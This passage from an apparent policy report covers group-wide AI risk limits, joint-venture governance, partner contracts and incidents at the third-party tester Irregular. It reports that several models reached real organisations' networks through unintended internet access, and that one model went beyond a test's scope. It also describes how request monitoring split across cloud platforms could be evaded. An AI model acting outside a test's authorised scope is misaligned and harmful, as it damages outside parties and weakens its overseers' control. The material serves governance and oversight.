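| | Equal split | Unequal split | Unequal split with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit A** | 0.40% | 0.70% | 1.05% |
| **Unit B** | 0.40% | 0.50% | 0.75% |
| **Unit C** | 0.40% | 0.30% | 0.45% |
| **Unit D** | 0.40% | 0.20% | 0.30% |
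| **Unit E** | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| **Sum** | 2.00% | 1.80% | 2.70% |
| **Reserve** | None | 0.20% | None; 0.70 points over the limit |

Moving allowance from one unit to another cannot help here, because no unit has any unused. The reserve would cover an increase of only about 11% across all five. The developer could add safeguards until the total fell below 2%, or release the model in stages. Releasing it first at Units C and E would add 0.15 and 0.05 points, using up the whole reserve. The other three units would have to wait until the developer reduced risk somewhere.

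The board could also raise the limit to 2.7%, and may have a good reason to, such as evidence that the model prevents more harm than it causes. But if the board raises the limit whenever a new model exceeds it, the limit does not restrict what the group releases. A board could make such routine increases harder by voting before the release date is set, publishing its reasons and getting an assessment from someone whose pay does not depend on the launch.

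### Central and local limits

Banks were unsure how much to decide at headquarters. When the Financial Stability Board consulted on its draft, respondents asked how far a group's risk appetite should extend to individual companies and business units, according to Investment Executive's *FSB strengthens risk management supervision*. The final text calls for limits on legal entities "as relevant", which leaves much to judgement. PwC's *Risk Appetite Framework* (2017) found that firms differed markedly in how they applied such frameworks.

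Local staff often know more than headquarters about how dangerous an agent is. An engineer at a hospital knows whether an agent can only read patient records or can also change prescriptions, while headquarters may see only a number of agent-hours. A uniform cap on agent-hours would treat both kinds of agent alike, so it might stop harmless work at one hospital and allow dangerous work at another.

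A uniform rule can also spread one error to every unit. UBS relied on AAA ratings in several parts of the bank, and this mistake hid risk in all of them. Suppose a developer gives its five units a formula that shows only half their true risk. The units report a total of 1.8% but carry 3.6%. If each unit had its own method and only Unit A made this mistake, the true total would be 2.5%. That is still above the limit, but someone might notice that Unit A's figure looked odd beside the others and check it.

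Leaving the limits entirely to the units would be worse. Each manager might reasonably accept a 0.7% risk, but five such units would have a combined risk of about 3.5%. Managers also have a reason to set high limits, since their own unit benefits from extra activity while the whole group shares the damage from an incident.

The parent can set the group's total limit, the definitions and each unit's maximum, and let units choose their own safeguards or adopt stricter limits. It could also have a second team check the estimates with a different method. If units run different monitoring programs, they are less likely to all miss the same attack, but some will have a weaker program than the best one available. The parent has to weigh the lower risk of a shared failure against the weaker monitoring in those units.

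The Financial Stability Board warns banks against simply copying their competitors' limits or adopting the regulator's. The same caution applies to AI developers, because if they all copied one figure, they would all share any mistake in it.

### Incentives that work against a limit

Growth targets can conflict with a limit even when nobody intends them to. If a unit has already reached its limit and must double its installations within a year, it has to halve the average risk per installation. A manager who gets a bonus for growth and nothing for safety work will be tempted to lower the risk estimate instead. The Financial Stability Board tells boards that pay should include incentives to respect risk appetite. A developer could also have someone other than the manager estimate the risk.

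Guaranteed returns create a similar pressure, because a parent that halts a unit's work may have to make up the investors' lost income. Under Section 23A, a bank's guarantee for an affiliate counts at full face value, however unlikely the affiliate is to default, according to Duane Morris' *Guarantees And Letters Of Credit* (2026). If OpenAI treated its reported promise to the Deployment Company's investors this way, it would record the entire guaranteed return as an obligation from the start. Directors would then know the largest possible cost of a halt before deciding whether to order one. The rule would also suit access permissions. A unit allowed to give 500 people an unrestricted model would count 500 against its limit, even if only 50 had used it so far.

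Cheap computing power can encourage a unit to grow, as cheap internal funding encouraged UBS's CDO desk. Suppose a developer charges its units $2 for an agent-hour and a unit sells the work for $2.10. The unit must sell ten million agent-hours to earn $1 million, so it has a reason to seek volume. Adding a charge of 15 cents an hour for risk would turn that profit into a loss, and the unit would look for work that paid more or was less dangerous. A companion law, Section 23B, requires American banks to deal with their affiliates on market terms, which limits hidden subsidies of this kind. A market price for computing power would still leave out the harm to other people, so an AI developer would need the risk charge as well. Little is public about what developers charge their affiliated units for computing power.

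Competition can also push a board to lift a limit. Morgan Stanley argued that its exemption would let it compete with its rivals on more equal terms. Jefferson (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair, said he was attentive to the argument but voted against the exemption. An AI developer's executives may make a similar argument to their board when a rival releases a stronger model, and the board, unlike Morgan Stanley, may not need a regulator's permission to lift the limit.

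## Binding subsidiaries and joint ventures

A unit's share of the group's limit has no effect unless somebody can make the unit keep to it. A parent that holds most of a company's votes can usually do so, but in a joint venture it may have to persuade the other owners. Little is public about how AI developers govern their ventures, so most of the evidence comes from company law and mining. The main case is Samarco, a Brazilian iron-ore company that the mining groups BHP and Vale each half-owned when its dam collapsed in 2015.

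### What ownership lets a parent do

A parent with more than half the votes can usually choose most of a unit's directors and, through them, its chief executive. With exactly half, it can block a proposal but cannot pass one alone. With less than half, it has only the board seats the other owners have agreed to give it.

Owners can also agree that certain decisions, known as reserved matters, need a particular owner's consent. These usually include the annual budget, large debts and acquisitions. A developer could also require its consent before the unit gives agents new powers, uses a new model version or raises its own limit. But consent rights mainly stop new activity, as does Regulation W's limit on a bank's dealings with its affiliates, so the owners' agreement also needs a right to halt existing installations.

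A safety officer inside the unit can report to the group instead of the unit's chief executive. The group should then control the officer's pay and dismissal, since otherwise the unit could punish the officer for reporting problems. In a joint venture, the other owners have to agree to this, and they may worry that the officer will pass their business secrets to the group.

A parent can also attach conditions to money, computing power and models. It might pay in stages, releasing each payment only after a safety check. These conditions don't depend on votes, so they can work at any level of ownership. They stop working once the unit can fund itself, buy computing power elsewhere or run a model from its own copy of the weights.

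| Tool | More than half the votes | Exactly half | Less than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Board seats** | Usually a majority | Enough to block, not to order | Only what the owners' agreement grants |
| **Reserved matters** | Mostly unnecessary, except to bind later owners | Often built in, because both sides must agree | Only if negotiated |
| **Safety officer reporting to the group** | The parent can usually arrange it | Needs the other owner's agreement | Needs the other owners' agreement |
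| **Conditions on money, computing power and models** | Yes | Yes, while the unit depends on them | Yes, while the unit depends on them |

### Duties to the other owners

Directors owe their duties to the company they direct, even if a parent company appointed them. English law requires them to promote the success of that company for the benefit of its members as a whole and to exercise independent judgement. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, directors of a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary may run it in the parent's interest. If the subsidiary has other owners, its directors must consider their interests too.

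Suppose a developer owns 60% of a venture and orders it to give up $10 million of work. The other owners bear $4 million of the loss. If the work was dangerous, the directors can defend the order because an incident would have harmed the venture itself. The order would be harder to defend if the work was fairly safe and the developer only wanted to move the venture's share of the group limit to another unit. The other owners could then argue that the venture had lost money to benefit the developer.

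The owners can reduce this problem by agreeing to the limit when they set up the venture. English law lets directors follow an agreement that the company has properly entered into, even if it restricts their later choices. The agreement could state how the parent may cut the venture's share and whether it must compensate the other owners. A parent that waits until the others have invested will probably have to accept weaker terms or pay for stronger ones.

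### Bringing in an acquired company

Before a purchase closes, the buyer can inspect the target's safeguards but risks penalties under American merger law if it takes control too early. The policy therefore needs a deadline, counted from the closing date, for bringing the target into compliance.

Financial reporting offers a precedent. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission allow a company to leave a newly bought business out of its annual assessment of financial controls for up to a year if it discloses the omission. A year would be too long for a consultancy that installs AI agents. Ode, Anthropic's installation venture, bought its second consultancy within about four months of launching.

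A developer could divide the deadline into stages. On the first day, the acquired company would get no new access to model weights or unrestricted versions. It might then have 30 days to list its installations and 90 days to meet the whole policy. Until the group had tested the company's safeguards, the company's gross exposure would count toward the limit, with no reduction for untested monitors. Any special access should lapse automatically if the company missed the deadline, because managers who have just paid for a business will be tempted to grant an extension. The 30- and 90-day periods are illustrative, and evidence is lacking on how quickly an AI consultancy could comply.

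### The Fundão dam

Processing iron ore leaves wet waste called tailings, a mixture of sand and finer, clay-like slimes. Samarco stored its tailings behind the Fundão dam in the state of Minas Gerais and raised the dam in steps, building each new level on tailings it had already deposited. The dam collapsed on November 5, 2015. More than 40 million cubic metres of tailings destroyed the village of Bento Rodrigues, killed 19 people and polluted the River Doce all the way to the Atlantic.

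Vale, Samarco and BHP's Brazilian subsidiary commissioned an investigation by four dam engineers, who published their findings in August 2016. O'Farrell (2025), the English judge who later heard the victims' claims, summarised the findings in *Município De Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Limited & Anor*. The original design relied on well-drained sand to hold back the slimes. After construction defects disabled the drains, Samarco changed the design and the sand became saturated. Slimes also spread into a 200-metre-wide zone that the design had reserved for sand.

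In October 2012 Samarco moved part of the dam's crest back so it could keep building while it repaired a drainage channel. It made only a preliminary sketch and did not consult the dam's designer. The new section stood partly over slimes. As the dam grew, its weight squeezed the slimes sideways and loosened the saturated sand above them, which suddenly flowed like a liquid. Three small earthquakes on the afternoon of the collapse probably hastened a failure that was already well advanced. The engineers' report covered only the immediate physical cause, so it could not settle what the owners knew or whether they were to blame.

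### What BHP could decide

BHP and Vale each appointed two voting directors and two alternates, who voted only when a voting director was absent. Samarco's business plan and annual budget needed 60% of the votes, and changes to its purpose or structure needed 80%. Because BHP and Vale were equal owners, neither could reach either threshold without the other. They could meet before a Samarco board meeting and instruct their directors. If a director refused, either owner could call a shareholders' meeting to carry out what the two had agreed.

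A proposal normally failed if the owners disagreed, but their agreement made exceptions. If they deadlocked over expanding the business, the expansion went ahead as long as certain conditions, including funding, were met. An independent expert settled deadlocks over technical matters. Each owner's veto was therefore weak in disputes over growth, where an owner worried about safety might need it most.

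The owners came close to using this deadlock rule over a fourth pellet plant, which would raise Samarco's capacity by 38.6% and produce more tailings. In December 2010, BHP's representatives were ready to approve the plant, but Vale wanted to wait. The project still lacked an environmental permit and agreements on where to put the waste, so Samarco's board postponed the vote until April. BHP staff worried that Vale might keep refusing. They knew they could use the rule, but Samarco might then have had to pay for the plant from its own cash flow. Vale eventually agreed to the plant.

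BHP could also stop its representatives on Samarco's board from approving large projects. Peter Beaven, later BHP's chief financial officer, testified that these representatives would not have approved an earlier plant if BHP's own board had not approved it the day before. BHP Brasil, which formally held BHP's stake in Samarco, had no employees in May 2012 and existed mainly to pass on dividends, so managers elsewhere in the BHP group made its decisions.

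Half the votes therefore gave BHP considerable power to refuse new investment. If Vale had objected to halting work on the dam, BHP might have needed the independent expert to settle the dispute. But the two owners usually settled matters beforehand, according to O'Farrell's account of the board, and a former alternate director could not recall a disagreement that led to a vote.

### What BHP knew

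Samarco did not have to follow BHP's internal standards, but in practice it had adopted them by 2008. Until 2013, BHP reviewed Samarco's own risk reports at a high level and copied them into its register. BHP then began to assess the risks itself and named its own staff as the "owners" of each risk and safeguard. Samarco had no internal audit team, so BHP and Vale audited it, and BHP's auditors checked whether managers had carried out agreed repairs on time.

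BHP scored each risk by multiplying a severity factor, from 1 to 1,000, by a likelihood factor, from 0.03 for "very rare" to 10 for "almost certain". A score of 90 or more made the risk "material". Even the worst possible event would score only 30 if staff judged it very rare, so BHP had a second test, based on the worst plausible outcome if every safeguard failed. If that outcome could cost $250 million or more, the risk was material whatever its score. This second test resembles a gross measure of exposure, while the score took safeguards into account. The register listed a failure of Samarco's dam as a material risk.

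In June 2013 a BHP risk manager emailed colleagues that the dam risk was now rated "Requires Significant Improvement". He asked whether the planned repairs were adequate and noted that a recent study suggested a collapse would kill many more people than BHP had assumed. Water seeped through the dam several times that year. On August 27, 2014, large cracks appeared near the section Samarco had moved back. Samarco built a supporting bank the next day and kept raising the dam.

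O'Farrell concluded that BHP knew or should have known of serious structural problems by August 2014, according to *High Court rules that BHP is liable for the collapse* (2025) by Cornerstone Barristers, the chambers of one of the claimants' lawyers. "Should have known" is a weaker finding than one that BHP's directors had read the warnings. The Law Gazette reports that the judge thought it "inconceivable" that anyone would have kept raising the dam after a proper stability analysis.

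At Citigroup, warnings about home loans may never have reached the desk that was buying mortgage securities. BHP had a reporting line, a risk register and regular audits, but the dam still kept rising. One weakness may have been that BHP made Guilherme Ferreira, its project manager in Brazil, responsible both for the fourth pellet plant and for five critical safeguards against a dam failure, including the dam's design and monitoring. He therefore had to help deliver an expansion that produced more waste and also judge whether the dam could safely hold it. A safety officer with no part in the expansion would not have had this conflict, but would still have needed the power to stop construction.

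After the collapse, BHP reviewed its major tailings dams, created a team for mining ventures that it does not operate and wrote a common standard for managing its interests in them. The standard binds BHP's own staff, but the company that runs a venture has to follow it only if the owners require it to. Evidence is lacking on whether the change has made these ventures safer.

### The judgment against BHP

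More than 600,000 Brazilians, businesses, towns and other claimants sued BHP's English and Australian parent companies in London. Both sides agreed that Brazilian law applied, and in November 2025 O'Farrell found BHP liable on two grounds. Brazil's environmental law makes anyone directly or indirectly responsible for a polluting activity pay for the damage, even without fault. BHP was also at fault under the Brazilian Civil Code because it had taken on responsibility for managing the dam's risks and then acted negligently.

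BHP argued that it had only monitored Samarco and used the ordinary powers of a shareholder. The judge accepted that voting on strategy or dividends would probably not make an owner responsible. But BHP's staff sat on Samarco's committees, set deadlines for its managers and took part in detailed operational matters. A separate claim that BHP had abused its power as a controlling shareholder failed. Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse* explains that, in the judge's view, only the subsidiary could sue for breach of a controlling shareholder's duties.

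Sidley's *Commercial Litigation and Disputes Update* (2025) calls the ruling against BHP the first to hold a parent based in Britain liable for an overseas subsidiary's actions. BHP owned only half of Samarco, so the case also shows that an owner can be liable for a company it cannot direct alone.

The High Court refused BHP permission to appeal in January 2026. BHP then applied to the Court of Appeal, alleging serious procedural irregularity, according to Serle Court's *Permission to appeal refused in landmark Brazilian dam litigation*. Clifford Chance's *Where foreign law is fact, is appeal a fiction?* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal also refused permission on May 6. A party normally cannot appeal such a refusal to the UK Supreme Court, so the findings on liability stand. When O'Farrell gave judgment, the trial on damages was due in October 2026. The claimants' lawyers have valued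 the case at up to £36 billion, but no court had yet decided what any claimant had lost.

A Brazilian court had earlier cleared BHP, Vale and Samarco of criminal charges over the collapse (*Brazilian court clears BHP, Vale and Samarco of charges*). The two results are compatible because a criminal conviction generally requires stronger proof than a civil claim, and Brazil's environmental law does not require claimants to prove fault.

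### When a group policy creates a duty

BHP's involvement in Samarco's safety counted against it in court. A developer's lawyers might conclude that a group-wide safety policy would expose the parent to claims for harm that a subsidiary causes.

In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), Zambian villagers sued the British mining company Vedanta Resources over water pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The UK Supreme Court held that owning a subsidiary does not by itself give the parent a duty of care to the people the subsidiary harms. Whether the parent owes that duty depends on how far it took over, supervised or advised the management of the harmful activity. The court applied the same reasoning in *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), where two Nigerian communities sued over oil spills, and described four ways a parent might come to owe a duty.

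- The parent takes over the management of the activity or shares it with the subsidiary.
- The parent gives bad advice or issues a defective safety policy, and the subsidiary follows it.
- The parent issues a policy and takes active steps, such as training and enforcement, to see that subsidiaries carry it out.
- The parent tells the public that it supervises its subsidiaries to a certain degree, even if it does not.

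The judges did not intend these as a complete list or a special test. In both cases they decided only that the claims were arguable enough to go ahead, and did not find the parent liable.

The US Supreme Court set a different test in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), which concerned pollution at a chemical plant in Michigan. Under the federal law on cleaning up hazardous waste, a parent is directly liable as an operator if it manages or directs operations specifically related to pollution. The parent must have helped run the plant itself, not just controlled the subsidiary that owned it. The court treated setting general policies, supervising budgets and monitoring performance as normal for an investor. It also presumed that someone who works for both companies acts for the subsidiary when doing the subsidiary's work.

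Under *Bestfoods*, BHP's general standards and its seats on Samarco's board would have been weak evidence against BHP. Ferreira's responsibility for the dam's safeguards on BHP's behalf would have been stronger. But *Bestfoods* interprets one environmental statute, and American claims over AI would usually rest on other laws. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), which arose from a fatal refinery fire, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent could be liable if it imposed a budget strategy and directed how the subsidiary carried it out, disregarding the subsidiary's interests, even though injuries were foreseeable.

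### Would firms avoid group policies?

The third way in *Okpabi* seems to penalise diligence. A parent that trains its subsidiaries and enforces a safety policy creates evidence that it supervised them, so its lawyers may prefer issuing optional guidance and leaving decisions to the subsidiaries.

Having no written policy protects a parent only if it also stays out of the activity. Under *Vedanta*, a parent that shares in running a dangerous operation can owe a duty of care. In the Samarco case, the judge relied on BHP's appointments, project approvals, audits and daily involvement, although BHP's standards did not formally bind Samarco. Linklaters cautions that this ruling on Brazilian law does not decide cases under other laws, but sees a parallel with English law, under which the parent's actual intervention also matters.

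This reply is weaker against a parent that controls a subsidiary's growth but not its safety decisions. In Brazil such a parent could still be liable, because courts there consider who financed a polluting activity and who profited from it. In the United States, *Bestfoods* would give it considerable protection, and *Forsythe* would expose it only if it went beyond ordinary budget control. Many leading AI developers are American, so some could reduce their legal risk by staying out of their subsidiaries' safety decisions.

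Whether that saves money also depends on how many incidents the policy prevents. In an invented example, a subsidiary has a 2% chance each year of an incident costing $1 billion, and a court would hold a passive parent liable 30% of the time. The parent's expected cost is 0.02 × 0.30 × $1 billion, or $6 million a year. If an enforced policy doubles the chance of liability to 60% but cuts the chance of an incident to 0.5%, the expected cost falls to $3 million. If the policy cuts the chance of an incident only to 1.5%, the expected cost rises to $9 million. A weak policy can therefore cost the parent more than having no policy, even though it prevents some harm to other people. Legislators could change this by requiring group policies or by giving some legal protection to parents that enforce them carefully.

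No court appears to have applied *Vedanta*, *Okpabi* or *Bestfoods* to an AI developer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let claims against Google proceed over a chatbot made by Character.AI, a start-up whose founders had worked at Google. Those claims concerned Google's own alleged contribution to the product, and the judge did not have to decide when a parent is responsible for a subsidiary. An English court could apply the existing rules to a British parent whose subsidiary installed a dangerous agent. If the parent had published a framework that it said covered the whole group but had never checked the subsidiary, the claimants could use the framework as evidence that the parent had promised to supervise the subsidiary.

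## Binding deployment partners and outside testers

A developer has no voting rights in most of the companies that sell, host, install or test its models, so it has to rely on contracts and whatever technical control it keeps over the model to hold them to a group-wide limit.

### What a contract can require

A licence sets out who may use a model, for which purposes, and whether the holder may retrain it or pass it on. It can also set the partner's share of the group's limit, such as a maximum of 50 people who can use a version with reduced safeguards. How well the developer can enforce these terms depends mostly on who holds the model weights. If they stay on the developer's servers, the partner only sends requests and receives answers, and the developer can block the partner's account within minutes. If the partner has a copy, the developer has to ask the partner to stop or take it to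 court.

Partners often have partners of their own. A cloud company might sell a model to a consultancy that installs it at a hospital, while the developer has a contract only with the cloud company. A flow-down clause obliges the cloud company to impose the developer's terms on the consultancy, which must then impose them on the hospital. European data-protection law already requires a company that handles personal data for a client to bind its subcontractors to the same duties, and the company remains fully liable to the client if a subcontractor fails to meet them. Without similar liability, a partner would have little reason to check what happens further down the chain.

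Contracts can also set a deadline for reporting incidents. American defence contractors must report a cyber incident to the government within 72 hours of discovering it, and many of their subcontracts must contain the same clause. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a contractor that seldom checks its systems can comply and still report very little. An AI developer's contracts would therefore need to require monitoring as well.

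Audit rights let the developer check a partner's records directly. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks' contracts with technology suppliers that support critical functions to include unrestricted rights of inspection and audit. An AI developer has no comparable law to rely on when negotiating with a cloud company, which may also invest in the developer and supply its computing power.

The developer's right to cut off a partner's access should include immediate suspension as well as termination after notice. A partner will probably want compensation if the developer suspends access over a suspicion that proves wrong. Suddenly shutting down an agent that a hospital relies on to order medicines could also harm patients, so the contract might let the developer remove the agent's most dangerous powers first.

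### Who can suspend a customer on a cloud platform

Cloud marketplaces bring in a large share of Anthropic's revenue, so much of its exposure depends on how those platforms supervise customers. In 2025, according to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, the service through which it sells models, Amazon ran Claude in accounts that Anthropic could not enter, and Anthropic did not see customers' prompts or the model's answers. Amazon used automated systems to look for violations of its own rules and the model maker's, and could suspend customers for them.

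Microsoft had a similar arrangement for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. It ran its own filters, its staff could review flagged conversations, and approved customers could opt out of that review. But when Microsoft began selling Claude through its Foundry platform in November 2025, it handled access and billing while the model ran on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic could therefore monitor use and block requests itself, which it could not do at Amazon.

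When the host monitors use, a customer's secrets stay away from the developer, which is one reason a bank might prefer to buy a model this way. But nobody sees all of the model's use. Suppose three platforms each investigate any customer that makes more than 300 suspicious requests a day. A criminal group could make 200 a day through each platform, or 600 in total, without triggering an investigation. It could also return through a second platform after the first had banned it.

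A contract could require hosts to share the identities of suspended customers, where privacy law allows, and to report totals for each kind of suspicious activity. It could also let the developer test a host's monitor with planted harmful requests. Without such tests, the developer would have to accept the host's estimate of its net exposure or count the gross figure. Little is publicly known about which of these terms cloud companies have accepted.

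### The safety board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI

Two companies can also agree to let a joint body approve releases. Microsoft and OpenAI set up such a process in 2021 under their Deployment Safety Board. It was supposed to review models above agreed capability levels before their first release.

In June 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022, before OpenAI released the model and without the board's approval. The claim came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said colleagues had told him about it. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft acknowledged that Bing had run small trials with an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Microsoft said the board approved them later.

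The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that nobody had told OpenAI's independent directors about the missing approval, and that one of them learned of it from an employee in a hallway. The joint board had authority to approve releases, but Microsoft evidently had enough access to start the trials without waiting for the board's approval. OpenAI could have made the approval harder to skip by keeping each new version locked until the joint board voted. Microsoft, its largest investor, might have refused the custody terms this would have required.

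The board's current status is unclear. Microsoft described it as an active part of its safety policy in October 2023. The companies' joint summary of their new agreement in October 2025 did not mention it, and neither company appears to have announced the board's closure.

### The tests run by Irregular

Irregular, a start-up with offices in Israel and the United States, tests unreleased models for several leading developers. In one kind of test, the model must break into a simulated company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Developers often switch off the public product's filters for these tests, so the barrier between the test environment and the internet is the main protection for everyone else.

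That barrier was missing in some of Irregular's tests in 2026, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic found the problem first. On July 23, after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident at the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by July 24, the earliest from April. On July 27 it notified Irregular and the three affected organisations. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

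Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but the environment gave it access. Either company could have caught the mismatch by checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the tests or reading them more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic added that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did.

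Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29, two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) described a misconfigured environment in which its model mistook a real website for the simulated target because the two shared a name. Meta confirmed its own case on August 5, and its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* reported that this was the third such disclosure in recent weeks.

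Google's disclosure came last. In September, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google had been one of the few AI developers not to have disclosed a security lapse. Irregular had told Google at the end of July about incidents in May involving three companies. According to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*, Google believed it did not have to disclose them because Gemini's safety mechanisms had ultimately stopped the model. This reasoning makes disclosure depend on how the model behaved, but the tester's barrier had failed regardless, and that failure mattered to every developer using the same environment.

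| | How the developer found out | What went wrong in the arrangement | What was to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Its own review, July 23–24 | A misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access; neither side caught it | Wider monitoring of test records and stricter checks on vendors |
| **OpenAI** | Notice from Irregular, July 29 | A misconfigured test environment | A review of scope, isolation, monitoring, conditions for stopping and incident notice |
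| **Meta** | Notice from Irregular | A misconfiguration by Irregular | No specific change announced at first; Meta promised a full retrospective |
| **Google** | Notice from Irregular, end of July | Unintended internet access, by Irregular's account | Irregular changed its testing processes after working with Google |

Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, on the change at the company. She also said Google had made sure the three organisations knew what had happened.

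Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the shared name to a human oversight and says the company will recheck names before each run. The company also plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, review more of the models' actions by hand, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. If so, a general promise of isolation is not enough, and the developer and the tester have to agree on internet access for each test.

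Irregular traces the disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, criticised Irregular's account for adding nothing to the earlier disclosures and for not giving the total number of incidents. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of Irregular's testing the problem affected.

### Audits and notice in practice

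Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. An auditor who read 100 records chosen at random would have had less than a 1% chance of finding one. An audit right would therefore have to cover automated searches of all the records as well as samples. Even a large search can miss incidents. *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million records and found a fourth incident, from January, that its first review had missed.

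A separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models, shows why notice needs a deadline. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access but had not told them which uses were allowed. On July 28 its security monitoring detected unusual activity, and staff contained it within about an hour. OpenAI says the institute told it on August 3 that an OpenAI model had gone beyond the scope of the test. A deadline of 72 hours after detection would have required notice by July 31. A developer may have less power to impose such a deadline on a government tester than on a company it pays.

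### One tester, several developers

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) described Irregular as a start-up that top AI laboratories trust to evaluate their frontier systems. The same weakness affected models from four competing developers. Each developer could have regarded Irregular as a small part of its own exposure, but a limit at any one of them would not have capped the total risk at Irregular.

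Sharing a tester also had an advantage, because Anthropic's discovery led to warnings for the others within days. If each had used a different firm, the others might have had to find the problem themselves. A contract could require a tester to warn every customer that uses an environment as soon as it learns of a fault there, without naming the customer that found it. Irregular said it delayed its public account until the affected customers had commented. Such a delay is reasonable for a public report, but not for a private safety warning.

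Spreading the work among several testers would reduce the harm from any one faulty environment. It would also give more organisations access to models with reduced safeguards, and the new testers might have less experience containing them. A developer could instead keep one tester and have a second firm check its environment before each series of tests.

Time pressure may also matter. Irregular says it usually has about 48 to 72 hours to complete evaluations involving thousands of simulations. It does not blame the incidents on this schedule, but a developer that demands results in two days leaves little time to check every connection. The contract could start the testing period only after both companies have approved the setup.

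### The bridging document on Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows what can happen when two companies leave a shared danger out of their agreement. In April 2010 a blowout destroyed the drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. BP was in charge of the well, and Transocean owned the rig and employed most of the crew. Each company had its own safety system, and they had signed a "bridging document" to join the two.

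The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found that the document the companies had agreed on dealt with six personal safety matters, such as the height at which workers needed fall protection. It did not cover major hazards that could destroy the rig, such as losing control of the well.

On the day of the blowout, staff from both companies misread a pressure test and did not realize that the cement had failed to seal the well. The presidential commission on the accident found that neither company had an internal procedure for running or interpreting this test, or had formally trained its staff to do so. A better bridging document could have supplied a procedure, though the crew might still have misread the test.

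Transocean also worked for other oil companies. In December 2009, one of its North Sea rigs nearly had a similar blowout, and the commission found that Transocean had not adequately passed on the lessons to the crew of the Deepwater Horizon. Irregular seems to have done better, since it warned other customers soon after Anthropic found the problem.

Although BP had hired specialists, an American judge in 2014 assigned it 67% of the fault for the Deepwater Horizon blowout, with 30% going to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, which had supplied the cement. Anthropic took a similar view of its own incidents when it said it would approach the fixes as though it alone were responsible.

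A bridging document for AI tests could name one person to confirm that no route to the internet is open, another to watch the logs, and a third with the power to stop the test. It should also specify who warns an outside organisation if a model reaches its systems. Anthropic and Irregular each had opportunities to check the connection, but if both had only a general duty to do so, each might have relied on the other.

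### When a partner changes owner

A reliable partner may be bought by another company, and a change-of-control clause lets the developer end the contract if that happens. OpenAI had such a clause with Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write software using AI models from several developers. Reuters reporters Shah and Kalia wrote that SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Anysphere, the start-up behind Cursor, in August 2026.

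On August 28 OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed to cut off access on November 12. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both companies. OpenAI also said it had a new level of accountability for how customers used Astra, its forthcoming model, and would not supply future models to Cursor.

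OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of a safety breach, and it had a commercial reason to withdraw access, since it sells its own coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal turned model access into a competitive weapon. A developer can use the same clause to keep a model away from an unreliable owner or to weaken a rival. Stating the safety grounds for termination in the contract would make it easier to tell which purpose the developer had.

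The agreement let OpenAI cancel only for a limited time after the change of owner, so a developer that did not track who owned its partners could miss its chance to cancel. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days. That gave programmers time to adjust, but it would be far too long if the new owner were already misusing a model, so the developer also needs a contractual right to suspend access immediately.

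On November 12, OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of ending it, without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed Cursor as Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, and gives Grok Build access to Astra. The threat of termination may have helped OpenAI obtain those protections, but OpenAI has not published the terms or explained why it changed its mind.

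IDC notes that after a cut-off, programmers could have kept using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own API keys, the codes that connect a customer's software directly to OpenAI. That use would have fallen under the programmers' own contracts with OpenAI, so removing Cursor from a list of partners would not have removed all the associated risk from the total.

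## Detecting breaches and stopping every unit

Even when every unit has accepted a limit, one may cross it unnoticed, or people may notice and let the work continue. JPMorgan Chase and Credit Suisse each lost billions of dollars after people let known breaches continue, despite having large risk departments.

### A reporting routine

Evidence is lacking on which routine works best across an AI developer's group. The sketch here adapts banking practice and uses invented figures.

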